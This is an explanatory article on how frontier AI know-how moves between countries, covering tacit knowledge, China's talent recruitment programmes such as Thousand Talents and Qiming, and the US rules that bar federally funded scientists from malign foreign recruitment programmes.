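# Restrictions on foreign recruitment and the transfer of know-how in frontier AI research

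## What frontier AI know-how is and how it moves between countries

Several governments try to protect their position in artificial intelligence by restricting whom researchers may work for, what they may see, and where they may travel. The United States denies research funding to some scientists who join foreign recruitment programmes, prosecutes engineers who copy company files, and requires licences before certain foreign employees may see controlled technology. China recruits scientists abroad and has reportedly stopped some AI founders from leaving the country. These measures concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. They target know-how, the practical knowledge needed to build something, whether or not anyone has written it down.

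Know-how matters so much in this field because it substitutes for computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that better methods alone halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The report also compares stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with stealing a method. Someone who steals the weights can run that model at once, while someone who learns the method gets no working model but can apply the method to every model they train afterwards, provided they have the chips, data and engineers.

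### The parts of know-how

The most public part of this know-how is the architecture, the design of the network. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. A developer who releases weights for download also has to disclose the architecture, since nobody could run the model without it. Developers routinely borrow architectures from one another. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), in which the model-hosting company Hugging Face describes how its team built an open model, reports that Alibaba's first Qwen models started from the architecture of Meta's Llama, and that Kimi K2, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, started from that of DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese model.

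Data preparation means collecting text, filtering it, removing duplicates and deciding how much of each kind to use. Companies publish little about these steps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, gave them an average of 15 per cent for the properties of their training data, the lowest average for any area. Only five companies disclosed the size of their data, and four of those develop open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

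Researchers disagree about how much this secrecy holds outsiders back. The Hugging Face team ranks data curation as by far the strongest influence on a model's performance. They note that intuition can mislead, since scientific papers look like ideal training data but can make a small model worse. A Redwood Research essay, *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, acknowledges that open-weight developers hide their data mixtures but argues that it probably doesn't matter much. Both views can be right if a competent team can find a good mixture on its own by running many experiments.

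Cluster engineering is the work of making thousands of chips run one calculation for weeks. Much of the software is public. Hugging Face lists Kimi K2 among the models trained with Megatron-LM, a framework that the American chip company Nvidia publishes. Using such software well is harder than obtaining it. Megatron-LM's core has 93,000 lines of code, and the Hugging Face team, using its own framework, ran into a bug in the code that splits the calculation between chips. The bug silently made the training worse without stopping the run.

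The training recipe combines these parts. It specifies the order of the stages, the settings for each, and the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Technical reports give recipes only in outline, if at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta issued no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4. The full recipe is in company code and internal documents, and in the memory of the people who wrote it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a single recipe usually exists in all of these forms, so a company that locks down its code can still lose the recipe through a conversation.

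Outsiders learn least about failed training runs. Hugging Face, unusually, disclosed that it restarted training its model after a trillion tokens (fragments of text) out of an eventual eleven trillion. Lewis Tunstall, who leads work on the later stages of training there, says most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. Companies keep logs of such failures, and their researchers remember what they learned.

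Spending figures suggest how much those conclusions are worth. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training runs for OpenAI's released models took 9.6 per cent of the roughly $5 billion it spent on research computing in 2024. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings made the estimates possible. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. A newcomer who knew which experiments to skip could in theory save much of that money. It is unclear whether followers do. Z.ai trails the frontier, yet its share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu do not draw a firm conclusion from three companies.

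### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and that documents do not convey, even when nobody wants to hide it. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea, and the sociologist Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974) is its classic case study.

The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which most physicists had thought impossible. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968, kept it classified for two years, and announced it early in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He later interviewed the North American laboratories that had helped them. The laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. It was also easy to tell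 whether a laser worked.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had hired someone from it. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what one publishes is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Written instructions could even mislead. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British group found impossible. Another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

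The knowledge spread through twelve links, only four of which involved a person moving to another laboratory for a long period. The others were visits and telephone calls, so a ban on changing jobs would have missed most of the links. Some hosts also answered every question a visitor asked but volunteered nothing else, which kept back whatever the visitor did not know to ask about.

Know-how can also be hard to transfer between countries. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) examined Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses. Physicists elsewhere spent years trying to repeat these measurements, and Collins stressed the importance of personal contact between the scientists.

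Training AI models is a skill learned partly through practice. Hugging Face calls it "a learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. It also estimates that two or three people could now carry out the main training run of a model like Llama 3, which suggests that a few people hold much of the relevant experience. Li Yaqi, who studies the Chinese and American technology sectors at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, argues in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* that when researchers stop moving between countries, so does "the tacit layer" of research instincts, laboratory culture and informal knowledge.

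The comparison has limits, however, because every laboratory had to build its own laser, whereas code can be copied exactly. Outsiders have also reproduced AI advances quickly from little public information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that a small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several other developers followed within months. In such cases, knowing that something is possible may be much of what others need to reproduce it. Similarly, most British physicists first heard of the TEA laser from a short note in *New Scientist*.

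Some of the most valuable AI ideas can be explained in a few sentences. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that the central mechanism of the transformer could have leaked through an overheard telephone call or a chat at a party. Rules about who may take which job can slow the spread of knowledge that takes months of shared work to absorb, but they can do little to contain such short ideas.

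### Five routes across a border

Know-how of all these kinds travels between countries by five main routes:

- Publication: researchers put out papers, technical reports and code that anyone can read.
- Open weights: a developer releases a model for download, and others study it, adapt it or copy its design.
- People changing jobs: a researcher takes a post in another country and brings along experience, including the memory of what failed.
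- Stolen files: an employee or an intruder copies code, documents or weights.
- Distillation: a developer trains its own model on answers collected from someone else's.

The movement of people is the easiest to illustrate. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, interned at Google and Meta, returned to China in 2019 and later founded Moonshot. More recently, recruiters counted over thirty senior AI researchers who moved from the United States to China within twelve months, up from fewer than ten the year before, according to InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026), a Greek report. They included Wu Yonghui, who left Google DeepMind to develop language models at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who went from OpenAI to Tencent. Such counts cannot show what the researchers taught their new colleagues, or how much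 of it those colleagues could have read anyway.

Estimates of each route's value are only rough. Epoch AI's essay concludes that a laboratory with a tenth of the frontier's computing power probably could not make up the difference. Copying methods through gossip, job moves or reconstruction from public information helps, but leading companies also copy their followers, and researchers move in both directions. Distillation looks stronger, and the essay's guess, with many caveats, is that it can cut the computation needed several times over. Distillation is also heavily used, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models.

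Helen Toner (2026), a specialist in AI policy, cautioned the US Senate Judiciary Committee against focusing only on distillation. She testified that it clearly helps Chinese companies, but that several other factors matter at least as much, including insider threats, cyber intrusions and the inventiveness of Chinese scientists. Controls on transfer do not affect what Chinese researchers discover themselves.

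### Rules that act on people

Governments have five kinds of rule that work by regulating individuals. None of them covers every route.

| Kind of rule | Whom it acts on | Routes it could reach in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties and funding bans | Scientists and institutions that take public money | People changing jobs, including part-time posts abroad |
| Criminal law on trade secrets and economic espionage | Anyone who takes or passes on protected information | Stolen files; secrets that a departing employee carries |
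| Export licensing | Companies, and the foreign staff or customers to whom they give access | People changing jobs; stolen files, by narrowing who can open them; distillation, if the licence covers use of the model |
| Immigration limits | Foreigners who want to enter or stay | People changing jobs, on the way in |
| Exit controls | Residents who want to leave | People changing jobs, on the way out |

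Publication and open weights are missing from the right-hand column. A government could forbid its researchers to publish or require companies to get a licence before releasing weights, but those rules would regulate publication itself. Once a paper or model is public, controlling the people who made it no longer keeps its contents in the country.

Disclosure duties bind people who depend on public grants, but private companies build most frontier models with their own money. Criminal law applies to those companies' staff, but usually only after the files have been taken. Prosecutors must also show that the information was a trade secret, meaning that it was valuable because it was secret and that its owner took reasonable steps to protect it. General skill does not qualify, so much tacit knowledge falls outside the law.

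Export licensing can apply earlier and more widely. US rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the United States as an export to that colleague's home country. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the Commerce Department went further in June 2026 and, for about two weeks, required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use two of Anthropic's models.

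Immigration limits may keep a foreign student from learning in an American laboratory, but they may also work against their purpose by sending home a researcher who has already learned there. InfoCom lists strict US immigration rules among the reasons that returnees to China give, alongside pay and the speed at which Chinese industry adopts AI. The US has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China has introduced a visa for scientists, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). But policy does not explain every departure. Zijing Wu notes in *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* that Yang had several ways to stay in America and chose to start a company at home.

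Exit controls can keep a person in the country, but that person can still pass on ideas unless the state also restricts publishing and telephone calls.

### Three questions for each rule

Judging a rule of this kind means asking whom it covers, what officials enforced, and what changed. The first two questions can usually be answered from the text of the law and from records of prosecutions, licences and refused visas. The answers can differ widely, because a broad rule may lead to only a handful of cases, and a narrow one may frighten people it does not cover.

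The third question is much harder because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the rule. A conviction for copying files proves that someone took them, but not that a rival used them or that the prosecution stopped other files from leaving the country. Know-how can also move by another route when one is blocked. A company that cannot hire a particular engineer may find the same method in a paper six months later, in which case the rule caused only a six-month delay. The importance of that delay depends on what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call an insight's shelf life. Some methods give their owner an advantage for years, but a six-month delay matters little if rivals would have found the method themselves within weeks.

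## China's talent recruitment programmes, from Thousand Talents to Qiming

Many American rules about whom scientists may work for are a response to Chinese recruitment. China runs the largest known set of foreign talent recruitment programmes, meaning efforts that a foreign government organises, manages or funds to recruit scientists, engineers or students.

The programmes grew out of a worry about emigration. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping, soon to be China's paramount leader, proposed sending thousands of students abroad, and thought the policy would be worthwhile if a tenth of them came home. Many of the best trained stayed away. *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of China's Science System* (Cao, Baas and colleagues, 2019) cites American figures showing that 90 per cent of Chinese citizens who earned US doctorates in 2005 were still in the United States ten years later.

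### From Hundred Talents to Qiming

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's leading state research institution, started the Hundred Talents Plan in 1994 for scientists under 45. It accepted part-time recruits until around 2004, when it stopped because too many people took the award and then rarely appeared, according to the US National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024). The Ministry of Education's Changjiang Scholars programme, which has endowed professorships since 1998, instead added more part-time posts because few people would commit to full-time ones.

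Li Yuanchao, who took over the Chinese Communist Party's personnel department in 2007, believed that the Party could recruit better by mobilising the whole country. His Thousand Talents Plan began in 2008, and cities announced targets. Beijing promised 500 recruits in five years, and the inland city of Jinan promised 150, which was more than it could manage. Officials who missed their targets reportedly faced no penalty. The plan at first offered only full-time posts, but the Party soon had to accept part-time recruits too. In a sample of 501 of the first 1,500 participants, 73.5 per cent were part-time.

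A youth branch, Young Thousand Talents, followed in 2010 for researchers under 40, and it required them to move to China full-time.

| Programme | Begun | Run by | People, by 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundred Talents | 1994 | Chinese Academy of Sciences | 1,930 from abroad |
| Changjiang Scholars | 1998 | Ministry of Education | 2,948 |
| Thousand Talents | 2008 | A Communist Party group for talent policy | 7,000 to 8,000 |
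| Young Thousand Talents | 2010 | The same Party group | 3,535 |
| Qiming | About 2020 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Not yet begun; later totals unpublished |

Cao and colleagues roughly estimate, by adding up the national programmes, that at least 16,000 scientists and entrepreneurs had been recruited back by 2018. Far more students returned in the ordinary way, with 480,900 coming home in 2017 alone, most of them with bachelor's or master's degrees. The programmes targeted the much smaller group who had good reasons to stay abroad.

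By 2018 American investigators were looking into scientists who had joined Thousand Talents, and China stopped promoting the plan. In 2019 the government merged five parts of it, including the youth branch, into a High-End Foreign Expert Recruitment Program. The better-known successor is Qiming, or "Enlightenment". For an investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2023), Reuters reviewed more than 500 government documents and spoke to three people who knew about the recruitment drive. It reported typical signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).

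Other recruitment remained public. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the state's main funder of basic research, has run the Excellent Young Scientists Fund (Overseas) since 2021, and Chinese universities advertise it in English. The foundation added a round in July 2025, as the Trump administration was cutting American research budgets, according to The East is Read's *China adds science funding for young global talents*. Strider's *The PRC’s 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that Beijing's city government has also proposed a "New Thousand Talents Program" for 1,000 top scientists. Strider sells intelligence about such recruitment, so it benefits commercially if the threat looks large.

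### How a recruitment works

Recruitment usually starts with an employer. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated nine Chinese notices about these programmes from 2011 to 2020, and several bar individuals from applying. Under the High-End Foreign Expert programme, for instance, a Chinese company, university or institute must apply on behalf of the foreigner it hopes to hire. Under the youth branch of Thousand Talents, employers found candidates abroad and then nominated them.

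Government officials and headhunters help employers find candidates. The education ministry asked its counsellors in embassies and consulates to list Chinese-born researchers nearby and find out who might return. In 2023 a Hangzhou firm advertised for people to help it find 5,000 overseas researchers for Chinese enterprises, and promised "diamonds, bags, cars and houses" to anyone whose candidate won a place. The city of Huzhou offered employers up to 1.5 million yuan for each successful Qiming nomination. The National Academies found, though only from anecdotal evidence, that personal ties worked better than publicity.

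The candidate then sends a CV to the prospective host. Under Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Call for Applications 2026 NSFC Excellent Young Scientists Fund Program (Overseas)*, candidates apply through one of the university's colleges, and the university reviews the applications before submitting them to the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC).

The central government gives recruits a title and a grant, and the employer and local government often add money, housing or help with schools and a spouse's job. A full-time Thousand Talents recruit could receive 3.5 million yuan (about $489,000) to start a laboratory, a settlement allowance of 1 to 1.5 million yuan, and 400,000 yuan a year on top of salary. A part-time recruit got 500,000 yuan for research, 30,000 yuan for each month spent in China, and the use of an apartment. Local offers can be far larger. Wenzhou, a city in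 Zhejiang province, was prepared to invest up to 200 million yuan, including research funding, in a single recruit to a provincial scheme called Kunpeng.

A recruit's obligations depend mostly on whether the post is full-time. *SUTCM invites global talent to join new round* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) advertises the Excellent Young Scientists Fund at a university of traditional Chinese medicine. Successful applicants must resign from their overseas jobs and work full-time in China for at least three years. Another host, the national disease-control centre, China CDC (2026), tells applicants that they may choose their own research direction and that foreigners without Chinese ancestry may apply.

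The US National Science Foundation publishes eight contracts as examples of what American law calls a malign foreign talent recruitment programme, one that imposes certain harmful terms and has ties to a "country of concern", a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. One of them, *Employment Contract*, is a part-time contract from 2016. The foundation blacked out the names and identified the employer only as a university in a country of concern, but the form, with its "Party A", "Party B" and official seals, is typical of Chinese contracts.

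Under the contract, the university hires an expert for five years, for at least 60 days a year. The expert's targets include training two to six students, some through exchanges, giving one to three academic talks a year, and inviting two to five well-known scholars to lecture. The university pays a salary, lends the expert a home, and promises to help with applications for talent programmes and research projects. It assesses the expert every year, after three years, and at the end of the contract. An expert who wants to leave early must give six months' notice, obtain the university's consent and return unspent research money.

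Two other clauses would cause trouble for a scientist who kept a job abroad. The first gives the university the copyrights, patents and trademarks that the expert acquires "during employment", unless the two sides agree to share them. It is not limited to work done during the 60 days, so a scientist who spent the other ten months in an American laboratory could owe the same invention to two employers. The second clause forbids both sides to disclose the contract's contents to third parties. A scientist whose American employer or funder asks about outside posts could not answer fully without breaching it.

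### What the youth programme achieved

Researchers know most about the youth branch because China published the names of its recruits. Shi, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful*, a paper in *Science*, studied the first four cohorts, chosen from 2011 to 2013. There were 721 awardees, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s return incentive scheme lures young scientists*. Shi and his co-authors compared 339 who had foreign doctorates, accepted the offer and worked in China for at least five years with 73 who declined and stayed abroad. The differences at the time of the offer, as given in Times Higher Education's *China’s Young Thousand Talents fails to attract ‘top’ scientists* (2023), were large:

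| | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Average research grants a year abroad | £3,700 | £25,300 |

Scientists who accepted offers ranked in about the top 15 per cent of early-career scientists in the United States with Chinese surnames, while those who declined ranked in the top 10 per cent. Most of those who moved were postdoctoral researchers working in other people's laboratories, and China offered them laboratories of their own.

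To see whether moving helped, the researchers matched the recruits with scientists who had stayed overseas. Both groups had earned doctorates at the same institutions, in the same fields and at about the same time, and had similar early publication records, according to HKU Business School (2023), where Wang works. Over the seven years after their return, the recruits published 27 per cent more papers than these peers, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). They wrote fewer papers as first author but many more as last author, the position that usually marks the head of the laboratory. The gain was largest in chemistry, the life sciences and engineering, and did not appear in mathematics or theoretical physics, where researchers need less equipment.

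Funding and team size account for most of the recruits' advantage. Once the authors controlled for both, the recruits "barely outperformed" their peers. The study may slightly overstate the programme's success because it excludes recruits who gave up before completing five years of work in China. As a lesson for other governments, Wang argued that the programme succeeded partly because the United States and Europe make it hard for young scientists to get grants of their own.

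In a later study of more recruits, *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether the title and its money mattered, or only the move to China. They collected data on 1,563 youth-branch recruits from seven cohorts between 2011 and 2018. For each recruit, they looked for scientists in the same discipline who had started publishing at about the same time and had a similar record. Some of these scientists had moved to China without the title, and others had not moved between countries. The researchers weighted the matched scientists so that their yearly papers and citations tracked the recruit's before the move, then measured how far the two diverged afterwards.

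Recruits published about 0.9 more papers a year and received 18 per cent more citations than people who moved to China without the title. They published about two more papers a year and received 34 per cent more citations than people who had not moved. The first comparison comes closer to isolating the programme's effect, but its publication estimate uses only 555 matched pairs, covering about a third of the recruits. The gains were smaller for later cohorts, and Huang and colleagues suggest this was because universities had begun to offer rival packages to people without the title. The study also had fewer years of data on recent arrivals.

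Both studies counted papers, which are public. They show that China turned promising postdocs into productive heads of laboratories by funding those laboratories. They cannot show whether any recruit brought confidential material, and a programme could do well on either measure without any improper transfer.

The pattern also holds for returnees in general, most of whom joined no national programme. Cao and colleagues identified them by the addresses on their publications. In 2017 about 14 per cent of returnees' papers were among the world's most-cited tenth, compared with 9 per cent for China as a whole and 20 per cent for Chinese scientists who had stayed in the United States.

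### AI recruits and the missing records

Very little of this evidence concerns AI. Huang and colleagues found that computer scientists were among those who gained most from the title, but their data stop around 2020, before the current race to build large language models. Paper counts would also be a poor guide to frontier AI, because companies leave so much of their research unpublished.

The Reuters investigation of Qiming found that the programme recruited in semiconductors, which AI depends on, and preferred people with doctorates from top American universities. Reuters could not establish how many experts the programme had recruited, but it identified Ma Yuanxiao, a chip researcher at the Beijing Institute of Technology, as a recipient because the institute's website listed him. DTEX, a company that sells protection against insider threats, traces recruitment into AI chips in *The Persistence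 of China’s Talent System* and reports that some city and district schemes use names that do not appear on any Western screening list. In one AI case that reached an American court, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, who had applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, with stealing Google's AI secrets.

Well-known AI returnees such as Wu Yonghui and Yao Shunyu may not have needed a state programme, since ByteDance and Tencent can afford to pay more than a ministry. Some such returnees may also hold a government title, but outsiders have no list to check.

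Records of China's talent programmes used to be better. Tim Khang of Strider told a US congressional commission that China's human resources ministry had counted 5,208 Thousand Talents recruits by 2015 and stopped publishing totals around 2017 (*Tim Khang Testimony*, 2025). In October 2019, the political scientist David Zweig took a list of programmes from the Thousand Talents website, which has since gone offline. He counted 13 national programmes and at least 183 local ones. Qiming does not announce its awardees and does not appear on central government websites. The US Defense Department stopped updating its own list of Chinese programmes because the names kept changing.

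Only scattered local figures remain. Zhuji, a small city in Zhejiang, reported more than 200 applicants in 2022, mostly for Qiming, but said that only eight of the previous year's successful candidates had come to China. Kunpeng had recruited 48 people by mid-2022 towards a five-year target of 200. These numbers suggest that generous offers often fail, though two local schemes are weak evidence for the country as a whole.

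Because the published totals stopped, it is hard to judge whether the American investigations reduced recruitment. A fall in visible recruitment after 2018 could mean that fewer people joined or that China stopped naming them.

### Ordinary schemes or channels for transfer

China's government says that Thousand Talents was meant to build an innovative economy and encourage talent to move between countries, and that it respected intellectual property. It dismisses American accusations of technology theft as politically motivated. Much of what the programmes do is common elsewhere. Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Professorship offers up to €5 million to bring a leading researcher from abroad, nominated by the host university. The United States' EB-1 visa category covers people of extraordinary ability. Part-time posts with targets also exist outside China. ITMO University in St Petersburg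 offers research professorships that require four months a year in Russia, four papers and a new laboratory, although American rules treat Russia and China as similar risks.

American officials accept that recruitment is legal but worry that a scientist may hide a Chinese post while taking US public money, pass on an employer's confidential information, or break export controls. A spokesman for the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates American defences against foreign spying, told Reuters that hiring top Western talent is often as good as acquiring the technology. Canada's intelligence service warned universities about Thousand Talents in 2020, and Australian concern dates from the same period. Officials also point to the programmes' aims. The 2019 guidelines gave priority to "stranglehold" fields, where foreign suppliers could cut China off. Xi Jinping had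 said in 2015 that overseas students were a new focus of the United Front, the Party's work to win support outside its own ranks.

The terms of the job matter more than the programme's aims in settling the argument, since any government would like to hire people who can fix its weaknesses. The National Academies report distinguishes between full-time and part-time work. Someone who studies in America and then goes home transfers knowledge once, while someone who travels back and forth can do so repeatedly, and may even run a laboratory in China that mirrors the American one. The history of the TEA laser supports this distinction, since most of the know-how passed through visits and telephone calls, and a part-time post pays for such visits year after year. If the contract also claims the scientist's patents and forbids disclosure, the American employer may not find out about the transfer.

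By that test the youth branch looks much like other countries' schemes, but the 2016 contract does not. Full-time recruits still take their skills and memories with them, as does anyone who changes jobs. Both kinds of post have carried the Thousand Talents name, so a ban based on the name would also catch people who simply moved home. Nick Marro, a China analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told Reuters that efforts to stop such leaks risk "turning into ethnically-charged witch hunts."

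The pressure has probably put some people off. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Chinese scientists with foreign passports or residence rights worried that joining a programme would cost them opportunities abroad or lead American authorities to investigate them. Others hesitated for different reasons, including China's politics and its weaker position in chips. Chinese companies had avoided the problem for some scientists by offering them jobs in their overseas operations, which one of the two people described as safer.

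## The US rules against malign foreign talent recruitment programmes

Most people in the United States may legally join a foreign talent recruitment programme, but scientists who currently belong to certain programmes cannot work on federally funded research projects. Staff of federal research agencies may not join any foreign talent recruitment programme.

### From the 2021 memorandum to the 2024 guidelines

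The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 ordered the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to set up an interagency group on protecting federally funded research from foreign interference and theft. According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), the group's work led to National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump issued in January 2021.

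For grant holders, NSPM-33 mainly requires disclosure. Agencies must ask applicants about their affiliations, other research support and any part in a foreign talent programme, both when they apply and during the grant. Agencies must also respond to violations, for example by ending the grant or removing the researcher from it.

Sections 10631 to 10638 of the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 bar agencies from funding any proposal that includes someone taking part in a malign foreign talent recruitment programme. They also require researchers to certify every year that they are not in such a programme. Congress made the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) responsible for keeping disclosure rules consistent across agencies (Congressional Research Service, *Research Security Policies*, 2024).

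Arati Prabhakar (2024), then OSTP's director, supplied the missing definition of a foreign talent programme, malign or not, in *Guidelines for Federal Research Agencies Regarding Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs*. It covers any programme, position or activity in which a foreign government, or any organisation based in a foreign country, gives an individual pay, research money, free travel, a title or another benefit. Read literally, that includes a normal job at a French university. A footnote quotes a narrower description that covers only recruitment efforts by foreign governments. The breadth matters because grant holders have to disclose every such arrangement, including harmless ones.

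On the same day, OSTP (2024) told agencies how to use common disclosure forms, which should help officials notice competing commitments and work that a foreign government already funds. In July 2024 it issued further guidelines for the research security programmes that certain institutions must run, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *New Federal Guidelines For Research Security Programs At Covered Institutions* (2024).

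### The two-part definition

Under Section 10638, now part of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, a programme is malign only if it meets two tests, one on its terms and one on its sponsor.

The test of terms requires that the individual receive compensation in exchange for at least one of nine things. Compensation includes cash, research funding, free travel, an honorific title and a promise of future pay. Four of the nine things make sense only for someone whose work involves a federal research award, which matters for private companies.

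| Harmful term | Depends on a research award? |
|---|---|
| Passing on, without authorisation, non-public information or intellectual property that a US organisation owns or a federal award produced | No |
| Having to recruit trainees or researchers into the programme | No |
| Setting up a laboratory or company, or taking a post abroad, in breach of a federal award's terms | Yes |
| Being unable to leave except in extraordinary circumstances | No |
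| Having less capacity to carry out an award, or having to do work that largely duplicates a federal one | Yes |
| Having to win grants from the sponsoring government, with the foreign host as recipient | No |
| Having to leave out credit to the US institution or funding agency, against its rules | Yes |
| Having to hide the arrangement from the funding agency or the employer | No |
| Having a conflict of interest or commitment that breaks a federal award's terms | Yes |

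A programme meets the sponsorship test if its sponsor is one of the four countries of concern or an organisation based in one of them, even if the government does not sponsor the programme directly. The Secretary of State can add countries to the group. A programme also meets the test if its sponsor appears on either of two lists, one of academic institutions and one of talent programmes, that the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) keeps under section 1286 of the 2019 defence authorisation act.

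Because both tests apply, a contract with a Saudi university could forbid a professor to tell anyone about it and still not be legally malign, although the National Academies included Saudi and Emirati schemes among programmes that may threaten American security. Under the statute's wording, a Thousand Talents post with none of the nine terms would not be malign either, but the Pentagon describes the programmes on its list as malign without that qualification.

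The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, released in July 2026, names five Chinese programmes, including Thousand Talents, Hundred Talents and a Changjiang professorship, and one Russian programme, Project 5-100. The programme list is unchanged from the previous year and does not include Qiming. A final entry covers any other programme that meets the definition in section 10638, so an unlisted programme can still count, and scientists have to work out whether a contract qualifies.

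### Exceptions for open science

Congress told agencies not to prohibit four kinds of activity. Researchers may give scholarly talks and publish scientific information that no other law controls. They may join international conferences, exchanges and research projects that share information openly and in both directions. They may advise a foreign student or write a recommendation at the student's request. The fourth kind is any other activity that an agency head approves.

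Prabhakar used the last category to protect many ordinary academic activities, including invited lectures, international peer review, sabbaticals, Fulbright exchanges, membership of foreign academies and the Nobel Prize, though sabbaticals and academy work must not conflict with the funding agency's interests.

The protection does not apply if an institution or programme on the section 1286 lists funds, organises or manages the activity. All the listed institutions are in China, Iran or Russia, so they would meet the sponsorship test by location alone, and the list matters more for these exceptions than for that test. It includes Fudan University, the Beijing Institute of Technology and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Tsinghua University appears only through its centre for international security and strategy. An American who gives a paid talk at a Shanghai Jiao Tong conference cannot rely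 on the exception, but does not join a malign programme just by giving the talk, because one of the nine terms must still apply.

In AI, the exceptions leave the most freedom to share know-how by itself. A federally funded professor may develop a better training method, publish it and explain it at an open conference in Beijing, provided that no listed institution runs the conference and export law does not control the information.

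### From disclosure to sanctions

The ban applies to a "covered individual", someone who contributes substantively to a federally funded research project and whom the funding agency designates. The Pentagon leaves the designation to the research institution and includes the key personnel named in a proposal, such as the principal investigator. A doctoral student who runs most of the experiments may therefore fall outside the ban, although that student may hold much of the tacit knowledge.

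Covered individuals must disclose any foreign talent contract when they apply, and must have completed research security training within the previous year. They must also certify that they are not party to a malign programme, and renew that certification every year of the award. The university or company that applies certifies only that its researchers know about the requirement and have complied with it, and does not vouch for what their foreign contracts contain.

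The ban applies to current participation, so ending a contract generally lifts it, although agencies may impose conditions because of past membership. The ban does not cover awards that researchers received or applied for before their agency adopted its policy.

Agencies also have power over foreign contracts that are not malign. The U.S. Code lets an agency demand copies of a researcher's contracts for foreign jobs and appointments, and have the university check them. If the obligations interfere with the funded work or duplicate it, the agency may replace the researcher, cut the funding, or suspend or end the award. It must prove any allegation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the allegation is more likely true than not. It should also, as far as practicable, let the accused reply and appeal before it acts.

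### How the agencies apply the rules

Five agencies distributed over 94 per cent of the federal research money that went to universities and other outside institutions in fiscal year 2023. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined their procedures in *Research Security* (2026). All five ask for biographical details, a list of other sources of support and a certificate that key staff have no ties to prohibited organisations. They differ in when they check the answers and in how much of the process they have put in writing.

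| Agency | When it checks | Written procedure for breaches | Written procedure for managing disclosed risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | When someone reports or suspects a problem | Yes | Yes |
| National Science Foundation | Reviews proposals against public and commercial data | Yes | Not complete; pilot under way |
| Department of Energy | Before selection and throughout the project | Interim only | Yes |
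| NASA | When someone reports or suspects a problem | Yes | No |
| Department of Defense | Reviews proposals against public and commercial data | Draft only | Yes |

GAO told the Defense and Energy departments in 2020 to write down how they enforce disclosure, and neither had finished by August 2025. The National Science Foundation told GAO that it handled disclosed risks case by case, using measures such as extra training, travel restrictions or removal from the project. NASA could not say when it would have a procedure because it had dissolved the responsible office in April 2025.

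A researcher who wants to contest a decision usually depends on the university, which holds the grant and responds to the agency. University and civil society representatives told GAO that institutions may put their relationship with a funder ahead of defending an employee. NIH officials said researchers could appeal without their institution, but none had done so.

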